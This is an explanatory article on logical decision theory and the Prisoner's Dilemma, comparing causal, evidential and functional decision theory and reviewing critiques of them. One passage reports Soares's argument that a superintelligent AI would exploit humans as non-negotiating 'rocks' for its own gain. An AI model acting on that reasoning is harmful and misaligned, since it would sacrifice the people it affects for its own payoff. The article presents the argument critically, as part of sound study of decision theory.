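# Logical Decision Theory: Which Agents' Decisions Depend on One Another

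## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the theories of choice

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice. An agent that follows one chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others have worked on these theories since 2009, at first on the internet forum LessWrong. They proposed them as rivals to causal and evidential decision theory, the two theories philosophers had long debated. In most everyday choices, all of these theories recommend the same act. They recommend different acts when somebody else reasons much as the chooser does, or can predict what the chooser will do. An LDT agent will then sometimes cooperate with a person whom a causal decision theorist would betray. To judge whether this is wise, one needs to know whether the other person's action depends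 on the agent's decision, even though no signal passes between them.

### The game

The usual place to test such theories is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried the game out on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them leniency for confessing and giving evidence against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, that is) and confessing as defecting. In the one-shot version they play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives the standard payoffs, here with one's own points first:

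| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| One defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Game theorists therefore say that defecting dominates. A player needs to know only her own payoffs to make this argument. But if both players act on it, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

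If the accomplices care about each other, or fear reprisals after prison, their payoffs change and they are playing a different game. People often try to escape the dilemma by adding such motives. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, offers a version that makes this harder. Two charities each firmly believe that their own mission matters more. Each knows something damaging about the other, and each has a secret meeting with the philanthropist who will divide the money between them.

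A better objection is that the dominance argument compares outcomes within a column, and so holds the other player's act fixed while one's own varies. If her act would have been different had one's own been different, one is not choosing between the 5 and the 3 in the first column.

### Three rules for choosing

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best physical effects. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would most like to learn she had done. A follower of LDT chooses the best output for the computation she is running.

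Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if one cooperates, and *q* the probability that she cooperates if one defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* points on average, and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Decision theorists accept this arithmetic but disagree about what "if" means in the definitions of *p* and *q*.

An EDT agent reads *p* and *q* as ordinary conditional probabilities. If the other player usually does what she does, so that *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4, so she cooperates. A CDT agent reasons that people in separate cells cannot affect each other, so *p* and *q* are equal, and defecting is worth 1 + *p* more than cooperating, whatever the value of *p*. For an LDT agent, *p* and *q* differ only to the extent that the other player's act depends on the output of her computation, so she cannot choose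 until she knows what kind of opponent she faces.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put the three rules into a common notation. Functional decision theory (FDT) is their version of LDT.

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb E\left(V\mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a\right)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb E\left(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\right)$$

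$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb E\left(V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline P,\underline G,\underline x)=a)\right)$$

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution (her beliefs) and *x* is what she has observed. The script 𝒜 is the set of acts open to her, *a* is one of them, and argmax gives the *a* that makes the expression after it largest. *V* is how much she values the outcome, 𝔼 is the expected (average) value, and the upright bar means "given". OBS and ACT are the variables in her model of the world for what she observes and what she does. *G* is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. In CDT the arrows stand only for causes, while in FDT some stand for logical connections. The expression with underlines is another variable, the output of her decision function on these inputs. She can reason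 about that variable without knowing its value, as one can reason about a sum before working it out.

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute do(ACT = *a*), one sets ACT to *a*, cuts the arrows leading into it, recalculates whatever lies downstream and leaves everything else alone. In one of Pearl's examples, which Arbital borrows, the season affects both the rain and a garden sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the season, whereas someone who switches it on herself can expect a wet pavement but learns nothing about the season. An EDT agent treats her own act as an observation, and a CDT agent treats it as an intervention. An FDT agent also intervenes, but further upstream, on the output of the decision function, so the change affects her own act and anything else that depends on that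 output.

FDT differs from EDT in ignoring correlations that don't depend on the agent's decision, as an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* shows. Suppose a parasite makes infected people fonder of cats. (Researchers once believed this of toxoplasmosis, though the finding may not have held up.) In a mixed crowd, 20% of those who stroke a certain healthy cat already have the parasite, compared with 10% of those who don't. Being free of the parasite is worth 100, and stroking the cat is worth 1. An EDT agent compares 0.8 × 100 + 1 = 81 with 0.9 × 100 = 90 and doesn't stroke the cat. A CDT agent strokes it for the extra point, holding her chance of infection fixed because stroking a healthy cat infects nobody. An FDT agent also strokes the cat, because whether she is infected depends neither on her decision function nor on a prediction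 of its output.

### Calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain the kind of dependence that does matter. Two calculators, perhaps of different design, are on opposite sides of the globe, and both add 6288 and 1048. If they work, both show 7336. Neither sends the other anything, yet anyone who reads one display knows what is on the other. If a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator shows, her note depends on the calculator causally, since she would have written something else if it had shown something else. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other at all, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

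Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two displays subjunctive dependence. A plainer name is logical dependence. Two events are logically dependent when both would differ if the same computation had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case, since the scribe's note would also differ if the sum did. Statistical dependence, or correlation, is not enough to make two events logically dependent.

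One objection is that this dependence is still causal, since all the calculators on Earth descend from the same few inventors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who found two calculators agreeing on opposite sides of the universe might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately. Yudkowsky (2009) gives an older and stronger argument in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both multiplying 123 by 456, and a person knows the exact starting state of each. By the usual rules for causal graphs, knowing all the causes of two events should leave no correlation between them. But if she has not done the multiplication and learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she will expect the same number on Venus, because she has learned the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph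 for the answer itself, with arrows to both displays. The graph can also account for faulty calculators. If two out of three show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, one concludes that the third is faulty.

The argument gives good reason to think that a reasoner needs such nodes to *predict* well. It does not by itself show that an agent may treat her choice as *setting* one. Causal decision theorists reject that further step. They can accept everything about Mars and Venus and still insist that a deliberating agent varies only a movement of her own body.

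For those who do take the step, a decision can play the part of the sum in two ways. The other agent may run the same computation, as a second copy of a program does, or it may contain a model of the first agent and act on what the model does, as a good forecaster would. The code need not match line by line in either case. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagines a program that never calls the agent's algorithm S but calls another, S′, which always returns the same output as S on the same input, so the output of S also determines what that program does. He also allows for weaker relationships, such as an S′ that agrees with S on only some inputs. The dependence is weaker, but still present, when a model sometimes errs or an agent acts partly at random.

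### An unfinished family

Dai's post came first, on 13 August 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. He wrote it because he had given up hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish a theory that forum members knew only in outline. Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because his agent does not update its probabilities on what it observes. Instead, it picks the output that would be best across all the programs it cares about. Yudkowsky followed within a week with a summary of his own timeless decision theory (TDT), which adds nodes for the outputs of computations to Pearl's graphs. FDT followed in 2017 and kept the graphs. Its preferred form resembles UDT in that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule from observations to acts.

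None of these is complete. Logic determines what a given program outputs on a given input, so for a program that outputs "cooperate", the clause "if this program had output 'defect'" describes something impossible, like 6288 and 1048 adding up to 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible, and they have no accepted account of which counterpossibles are true. Classical logic can't separate the true ones from the false ones, because it lets anything follow from a contradiction.

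Yudkowsky and Soares show that the problem remains even if the agent asks "what if I used a different decision function?", which is at least possible. A predictor has forecast the output of the function the agent really uses. To keep the forecast consistent with the imagined act, the agent must suppose that the predictor treats the real function as if it behaved like the substitute, which is again an impossible supposition. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT comes with no method for computing the probabilities it needs, and would replace the impossible supposition with an ordinary contingent one. The difficulty is that any replacement would still have to carry over to copies and predictors in the right way.

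Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. This is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician does that while she does not know the answer, whereas an agent who understands its own code well enough may come to know what it will output. According to Arbital, anyone who must imagine that 91 is prime should at least imagine it prime every time. That is a reason not to suppose that one copy of a computation defects while another copy, on the same input, cooperates, but it helps much less with two computations that are only similar.

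Working versions exist for special cases. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe one that uses graphs and one that uses proof search, in which the agent assumes an output and derives what follows. Proof search gives odd results in some edge cases. The graphs work once drawn, but there is no general method for drawing them, and according to Arbital it is doubtful that they can capture much beyond the same algorithm running in two places. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later philosophical paper on FDT, says that a full statement of the theory would need, among other things, a theory of "algorithmic similarity". In a more recent attempt, *Operationalizing FDT*, the agent checks the graph against her own probabilities, but the procedure still begins with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which.

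So "LDT" is partly a placeholder. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares 2022) uses the label for FDT, UDT and their relatives, and LDT's proponents on Arbital expect the principle of rational choice, once someone completes it, to belong to this family. The missing piece hardly matters for exact copies of a program, since there is only one sensible way to draw the arrows. For two strangers who think somewhat alike, a claim about what LDT agents would do is no more reliable than somebody's judgement about where the arrows go.

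## A rock marked "cooperate": what makes a negotiating partner

In his 2022 essay, Soares imagines an LDT agent whose opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a rock marked "cooperate". She defects because the rock's move is the same whatever she does, and defecting gets her 5 points while cooperating would get her 3.

LDT agents cooperate with some opponents, but only because they expect to get more of what they want that way. Soares was arguing against a common belief that they are friendly, at least to one another. He makes the same point with a parody of Newcomb's problem. In the original, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and LDT agents do take it alone. In the parody, a being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in box A and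 $1,000 in box B, then offers the agent either or both, adding that she has already chosen whether to fill box A. The LDT agent takes both, because Omicron never predicted anything and box A would have been just as full if the agent's decision procedure had told it to leave box B.

A negotiating partner is an agent whose action depends on the output of one's own decision procedure, so that it would have acted differently if that output had been different. Neither the rock nor Omicron meets this condition. Cooperating is not enough, since the rock always cooperates. A partner does not need goodwill either. A ruthless opponent qualifies if it cooperates with exactly those players it correctly expects to cooperate.

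The philosopher Peter Danielson favoured much the same rule before LDT had a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "reciprocal cooperation" as cooperating if the other player would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, and otherwise defecting. David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" requires only the first condition, that the other player would cooperate with a cooperator. Against a player who cooperates unconditionally, Gauthier's rule therefore earns 3 points and Danielson's earns 5.

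### How much dependence is enough

Let *p* again be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent's procedure outputs "cooperate", and *q* the probability that it cooperates if the procedure outputs "defect". The other player's sensitivity is *p* − *q*. For the rock, both probabilities are 1, so its sensitivity is 0. A rock marked "defect" and a player who tosses a coin also have a sensitivity of 0. An exact copy of the agent in the same situation has a sensitivity of 1. A player who reliably does the opposite of the agent has a sensitivity of −1, so the agent should defect and collect her 5 points.

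A little sensitivity does not yet make cooperation worthwhile. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so cooperation pays when

$$3p > 1 + 4q$$

or, writing *s* for the sensitivity *p* − *q*, when

$$s > \frac{1+q}{3}.$$

How much sensitivity the agent needs depends on how the opponent treats defectors. If the opponent never cooperates with them, a sensitivity above 1/3 is enough. The required sensitivity rises with *q*, and no opponent can meet it once *q* reaches 1/2, because *p* cannot exceed 1. In a one-shot game, leniency toward defectors therefore makes a player a worse partner, and the agent should defect against anyone who would cooperate with a defector more than half the time, even if that player would certainly cooperate with a cooperator.

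It is often easier to estimate how frequently two players make the same move. Suppose the other player matches the agent's move with probability *r*, whichever move it is. Then *p* is *r* and *q* is 1 − *r*, and the condition becomes 3*r* > 5 − 4*r*, which holds when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 70%, cooperating is worth 2.1 points and defecting 2.2, so the agent should defect.

Other payoffs put the bar elsewhere. Write *T* for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator (the temptation), *R* for mutual cooperation (the reward), *P* for mutual defection (the punishment) and *S* for being the one who cooperates alone (the sucker's payoff). If the moves match, the agent gains *R* − *P* by cooperating rather than defecting. If they don't match, she loses *T* − *S*. Cooperation pays when *r*(*R* − *P*) is greater than (1 − *r*)(*T* − *S*), which gives

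$$r > \frac{T-S}{(T-S)+(R-P)}.$$

| *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 71% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50.05% |

The last row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, which has dollar payoffs. Cooperating there risks an extra $1,000 to gain nearly $1 million, so it is worthwhile even if the other player matches one's choice only slightly more often than chance. The match rate must still be better than chance, because *T* − *S* is greater than *R* − *P* in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

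### What a similarity score tells a player

People seldom know *p* and *q* separately. More often they hear something vaguer, such as that the other player is "80% similar". In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to nine language models and gave each a score for its similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The scores weren't based on any measurement. When the researchers left similarity out, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they included the score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning as a causal decision theorist would that the other player decides separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and never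 at higher scores.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly argued from their own payoffs and hardly ever appealed to the total welfare of both players. Higher-scoring models more often argued that similar reasoners would reach the same decision. So the models were doing roughly what Soares describes, cooperating because it seemed to benefit them.

Whether cooperating was the better choice depends on what the other player does when it doesn't make the same move, which the score left open. Several models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move as they did. A few models assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite, which gives the 71% bar with the standard payoffs. More often they assumed that it would otherwise defect, so *q* is 0, *p* is the score itself, and the bar drops to 1/3. A player told "70%" should defect on the first reading and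 cooperate on the second.

Kundu and colleagues remove the ambiguity in a formal model. Both players start with the same strategy, and *b* is the probability that if one of them switches, the other makes the same switch. In effect *b* is the sensitivity, though they interpret it as evidence about the other player, as EDT would. With the standard payoffs, a player in a cooperating pair has no reason to switch once *b* is at least 1/2, and a player in a defecting pair has a reason to switch once *b* is above 1/3. These thresholds are the ends of the range worked out above.

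The experiment provides little evidence about whether language models can recognise real dependence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Even a carefully measured score would show only how often two players have agreed, and it also matters to an LDT agent why they agreed.

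### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is the standard example of a strong correlation that should not count. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal lung cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. People cannot tell whether they have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

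Suppose that people with the lesion smoke and people without it don't. An EDT agent refrains, because refraining goes with a 99% chance of escaping cancer, worth $990,000, while smoking goes with a 1% chance, worth $10,000, plus $1,000 for the pleasure of it. If one treats the lesion as an opponent and sparing her life as its cooperative move, the observed frequencies look like a *p* of 0.99 and a *q* of 0.01, which few human partners would match. But the lesion's sensitivity is 0, because no output of her decision procedure would change whether she has it. LDT and CDT agents both smoke, just as the LDT agent strokes the cat in the parasite example.

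*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) treats this association as ordinary statistical confounding, in which two things are associated because they share a cause. In Pearl's example, rain and the use of a sprinkler are associated because both depend on the season.

The example is useful because it can have the same table of probabilities as Newcomb's problem, with "no cancer" in place of "predicted to take one box" and "alive" in place of "full". An EDT agent therefore treats the two problems alike, taking one box and refraining from smoking. A CDT agent can also use the same causal graph for both, and she takes both boxes and smokes. An FDT agent needs two different graphs. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the output of her decision function to the prediction, because the predictor's model of her goes through the same reasoning. The lesion contains no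 such model, so her graph for that problem has no arrow from the output to the cancer.

A causal decision theorist may suspect that FDT's proponents draw its arrows wherever they need them to get the answer they want. Yudkowsky and Soares have a test that she can apply using her own theory. She would gladly accept a binding commitment to take a single box that takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke that takes effect before the cancer spreads. So by her own theory the two problems differ in a way that matters, even though their probabilities are identical. She can still reply that a commitment made beforehand causes the forecast and a choice made afterwards does not, so the test shows where the difference lies but not that a later choice should respond to it.

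Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion works by making people want to smoke, so an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the tickle of desire, and it lets an EDT agent smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and even call the problem badly confused. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation the agent is worried about would not exist. They recommend that philosophers drop the example.

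Their replacement, which they call XOR blackmail, is harder to escape. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that he sends it only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. On reading it, an EDT agent pays, since paying would be proof that the house is sound. An FDT agent keeps her money, because the termites are there or not there whatever her procedure outputs. This time the predictor is modelling the agent, but the model affects only whether he sends the letter, not whether there are termites.

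A virus also fails the test, though it is less inert than a lesion or a rock. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) describe a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. It almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. They add that if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutated according to the prediction, the host might well negotiate with it. They use the example to defend PrudentBot, their program that exploits unconditional cooperators. They observe that almost anything can be made an unconditional cooperator by choosing the right dilemma,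 so an agent who felt bound to return every such favour would never run out of favours to return.

### When it pays to spare a rock

Soares allows one exception, which can arise when the rock is not the only opponent in the world. Suppose the agent will meet a random opponent from a population that is 10% rocks and 90% judges. A judge cooperates only with players who would cooperate both with it and with a rock. If the agent's policy is to cooperate with everyone, she gets 3 points whomever she meets. If her policy is to defect against rocks, she gets 5 points from a rock but only 1 from a judge, because the judges defect against her. That averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points, so she does better by cooperating with rocks.

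Sparing rocks and exploiting them score the same when rocks make up half the population, since half of 5 plus half of 1 is 3. The earlier inequality still applies, but to a policy instead of a single move. Everyone cooperates with an agent who spares rocks, so *p* is 1. Only the rocks cooperate with an agent who exploits them, so *q* is the share of rocks, and cooperation does better only if *q* is below 1/2. The rocks still don't respond to the agent's choice. The agent's negotiating partners are the judges, and they bargain over how it treats rocks.

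For this to work, the agent must choose her policy as a whole, as in UDT and the preferred form of FDT. She then does not exploit a rock even when she can see that it is one. An agent who first saw that she was facing a rock, and then considered only the points still available, would exploit it, and the judges would have predicted that.

Most real populations would also contain players who cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with them, regardless of how that player treats rocks. The agent gets 3 points from each of them under either policy, so they don't affect the comparison. An agent who exploits rocks gains 2 extra points from each rock and loses 2 with each judge, so sparing rocks scores better only if judges outnumber rocks. If some games have higher stakes than others, the agent should weight each rock or judge by the stakes of that game.

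Soares counts this way when he argues that the real mix is different and that LDT agents exploit rocks in practice. He has in mind a superintelligent AI deciding what to do with humans, who probably behave like rocks and have a lot it could use. He doubts that all the other minds the AI might ever deal with could offer it enough to outweigh what it would gain by exploiting humans. He also doubts that many of those minds would object, since he thinks anyone who dislikes being exploited should stop behaving like a rock, and he sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating with one.

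The argument rests on his judgement of which minds exist and what they own, which he supports with neither a survey nor a model. In his favour, a judge who meets an exploiter of rocks gets 1 point where a less principled player would get 3, so judges should be rare unless their threat changes how others behave. Such a threat might sometimes work. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), where strategies are transparent to one another, people who want the greatest total welfare do best to submit conditionally generous strategies, and under some settings the strategies that enforce good conduct win because they deter bad conduct. That gives altruists a reason to build enforcers, though not necessarily ones that protect rocks.

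Barasz and colleagues prove that if two programs of the kind they study behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no strategy is safe from every possible judge. One of their examples, TrollBot, cooperates only with players it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. They say that one should not expect TrollBots to arise naturally, but leave open whether a formal argument can support that expectation.

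## Two copies of one program

An opponent who runs the same program as the agent is as far from a rock as an opponent can be. Yudkowsky and Soares open their case for FDT with such an opponent, in a problem they call the psychological twin dilemma. An agent and her twin each choose to cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and with no way to communicate. Both know that they reason alike and reach their conclusions from the same considerations. The agent's winnings are:

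| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons as she does in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Here defecting earns her exactly $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. She may well foresee this outcome, but she still defects, because defecting earns her $1,000 more even when her twin is certain to defect.

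An EDT agent treats her own act as evidence about what her twin did. Whichever act she chooses, her twin has almost certainly chosen the same one, so she expects about $1,000,000 if she cooperates and about $1,000 if she defects, and she therefore cooperates.

An FDT agent compares the same two figures, but doesn't treat her act as evidence of what her twin will do. She notices that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, so they will both reach the same conclusion. She prefers that they both conclude "cooperate", so she cooperates, and so does her twin. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference from CDT with an old distinction between a type, such as the word "the", and its tokens, the separate printings of that word on a page. A CDT agent varies only her own act, which is one token, while an FDT agent varies the type and so changes all its tokens together.

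Each twin needs to know only that they are twins and face the same problem. Neither has to simulate the other or read her code, so they avoid the regress of modelling someone who is modelling them. They do need this knowledge, because two identical LDT agents who each mistook the other for a rock would both defect.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the boldest case for cooperating. It argues that the agent controls her algorithm's output and, because her twin runs the same algorithm, controls her twin's output too. A causal decision theorist will again accept that the two outputs match but deny that this gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

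Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, firmly thinks Twinky should confess. In his version, she and her clone get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Schwarz thinks people who want cooperative agents should change what the agents care about instead of how they decide. If Twinky minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, she will try to reduce their combined sentence. That is two years if both stay silent and ten years otherwise, so silence is never worse than confessing.

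This may be good engineering, but like any added motive, it changes the game. It also makes the agent generous to people who are nothing like her. With the dollar payoffs, a CDT agent who cared equally about both players would give up $1,000 to give an extra $1,000,000 to somebody she knew would defect. An FDT agent can stay selfish and still cooperate with her twin. Schwarz concedes that selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think that makes its advice rational.

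### What counts as the same computation

The twins cooperate because they run the same computation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same computation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then negates it, which is a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks that only the users' reading of the display could settle which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. Whether a twin runs the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation, and FDT would give no definite advice.

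The example counts against sameness more than against dependence. On either reading, both displays depend on the sum of 6288 and 1048, and both would change if that sum were different. If a twin's "cooperate" and "defect" buttons were swapped, its decision and the agent's would depend on one another just as much. The agent would need to know about the swap, but that is an ordinary fact about what each button does.

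MacAskill expects dependence to have the same problem, and he gives a more difficult argument for this. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from the states of a physical process to the states of an abstract machine. There are usually many such mappings, so one process may count as running many algorithms at once. Suppose that, under one of these mappings, part of the US economy runs the agent's algorithm. When she imagined deciding differently, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and the difference in the economy could outweigh the immediate stakes of her choice.

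Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied beneath MacAskill's post that such problems are not unique to FDT. EDT also has trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. Other defenders say they need facts about which computations are running for other purposes too, such as saying which physical systems can suffer. They agree that a good account should rule out accidental matches, and admit that they don't have one. A natural restriction would be to count only simple mappings that also hold for inputs the process never received. Twins would easily pass that test and an economy almost certainly would not, but some cases in between would remain doubtful.

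Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they are agnostic about whether computations exist as objects. They write as if the twins' decisions depend on a shared function because that is simpler to explain, but one could instead say that the decisions depend on each other. This second description avoids some metaphysics, but an agent still has to decide which events in the world to count as dependent on its decision.

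Schwarz objects that FDT treats too many agents' decisions as dependent on one another. Supposing that FDT recommends an act means supposing that it recommends the act to every FDT agent in history who faced the same choice. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent would.

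One of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is contradictory if the dependence is perfect. The father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back, with no ancestor to start the line. Schwarz replied that he had meant the dependence to be strong but imperfect, which removes the contradiction. Perhaps a better answer is that father and son may not have had the same input. The first FDT agent in the family had a father who did not follow FDT, so his own existence did not depend on what FDT advises, and he would have had no reason to choose misery.

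Schwarz also asks what an agent may hold fixed about *other* problems. Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem 1 and another in problem 2. If the agent imagines a different recommendation in problem 1, may she assume that the recommendation in problem 2 stays the same? If not, she will sometimes choose an act in problem 1 because of what a different act would achieve in problem 2. This difficulty doesn't arise for exact copies with exactly the same input, but it does as soon as one twin's door is labeled "Room 1" and the other's "Room 2".

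### How closely related are two programs?

Exact copies are rare, and critics have questioned how the theory applies to agents that are merely similar. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) asks whether a change in one's own algorithm would also change that of one's brother, or of an almost exact copy of oneself. It asks the same about Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two successive versions of a language model, and doubts that such questions could have answers. Comparing source code character by character does not help, since two programs that differ only in a comment would count as different.

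A contributor to LessWrong has tried to turn relatedness into a number. The thought behind it is that one would still cooperate with a twin whose fingernail was slightly longer. One should be warier of a program that gives the same answer for entirely different reasons, because a small change of input could drive the two apart. The formula therefore compares the outputs of two programs and then works backwards through their earlier states:

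$$D(p_1,p_2)=d(o_1,o_2)+1-\exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{\min(l_1,l_2)}\gamma^{k}\,d\big(t_1[l_1-k],\,t_2[l_2-k]\big)\right)$$

The programs *p*₁ and *p*₂ run on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. They halt after *l*₁ and *l*₂ steps with outputs *o*₁ and *o*₂, and *t*₁[*n*] is the state of the first program's tape after *n* steps. The function *d* measures how different two strings are, for instance by counting the positions at which they differ. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early states matter less than late ones. A low *D* means the programs are closely related, and identical programs have a *D* of 0.

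Suppose program A starts with the tape 0000, changes it to 0110 and halts at 1011. With γ at one half, here is how some other programs compare with it:

| Program | Successive tapes | Difference in output | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of A | 0000, 0110, 1011 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits a step, then always writes 1011 | 0000, 0000, 1011 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Reaches 1011 by another route | 0000, 1001, 1011 | 0 | 0.86 |
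| Copies A but slips on the last bit | 0000, 0110, 1010 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Runs A, then flips every bit | 0000, 0110, 1011, 0100 | 4 | 4.86 |

For the last program, the outputs differ in all four places, which contributes 4. If we count back from the end, its 1011 lines up with A's 0110, which differs in three places, and its 0110 lines up with A's 0000, which differs in two. The discounted sum is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2, and 1 − *e*⁻² is 0.86.

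These scores are nearly the reverse of what an LDT agent needs. The program that always writes 1011 scores as the closest to A after an exact copy, even though its output does not depend on A's at all. The most distant is the program that flips every bit, whose output depends completely on A's. If the outputs were moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that program would have a sensitivity of −1. As another LessWrong contributor pointed out, a distance cannot express this because it is never negative. A more basic problem is that the formula uses only a single run of each program, while dependence concerns what would have happened if the run had gone differently.

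The formula's inventor thought it naive and went on to a second version, which flips cells of the tape partway through a run to measure how much each cell influences a given output bit, then compares the two programs' patterns of influence. This is closer to the right question, but the score still goes up whenever the two output bits differ, and two programs that do the same work in a different order still look unrelated.

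*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) measures how informative program X is about program Y using a good forecasting algorithm, one that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations it hasn't run. X is more informative about Y the more the algorithm's probabilities for Y's output change when it is given X's output. One could measure this change as the drop in the algorithm's uncertainty about Y's output, or as the rise in the probability it assigns to Y's true output.

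TsviBT's example uses two unrelated, hard-to-predict programs, X and Y, that each output 0 or 1. A third program, Z, runs both and outputs 1 if their answers differ. At first the forecaster gives each possible output a probability of 50%. Once it learns Y's output, a forecaster with limited time can spend all its effort on X, and its probability for Z's true output might rise to 80%. The measure reflects this improvement, because working out Y was part of predicting Z. In ordinary information theory, Y's output would carry no information about Z, since X would still be equally likely to output 0 or 1.

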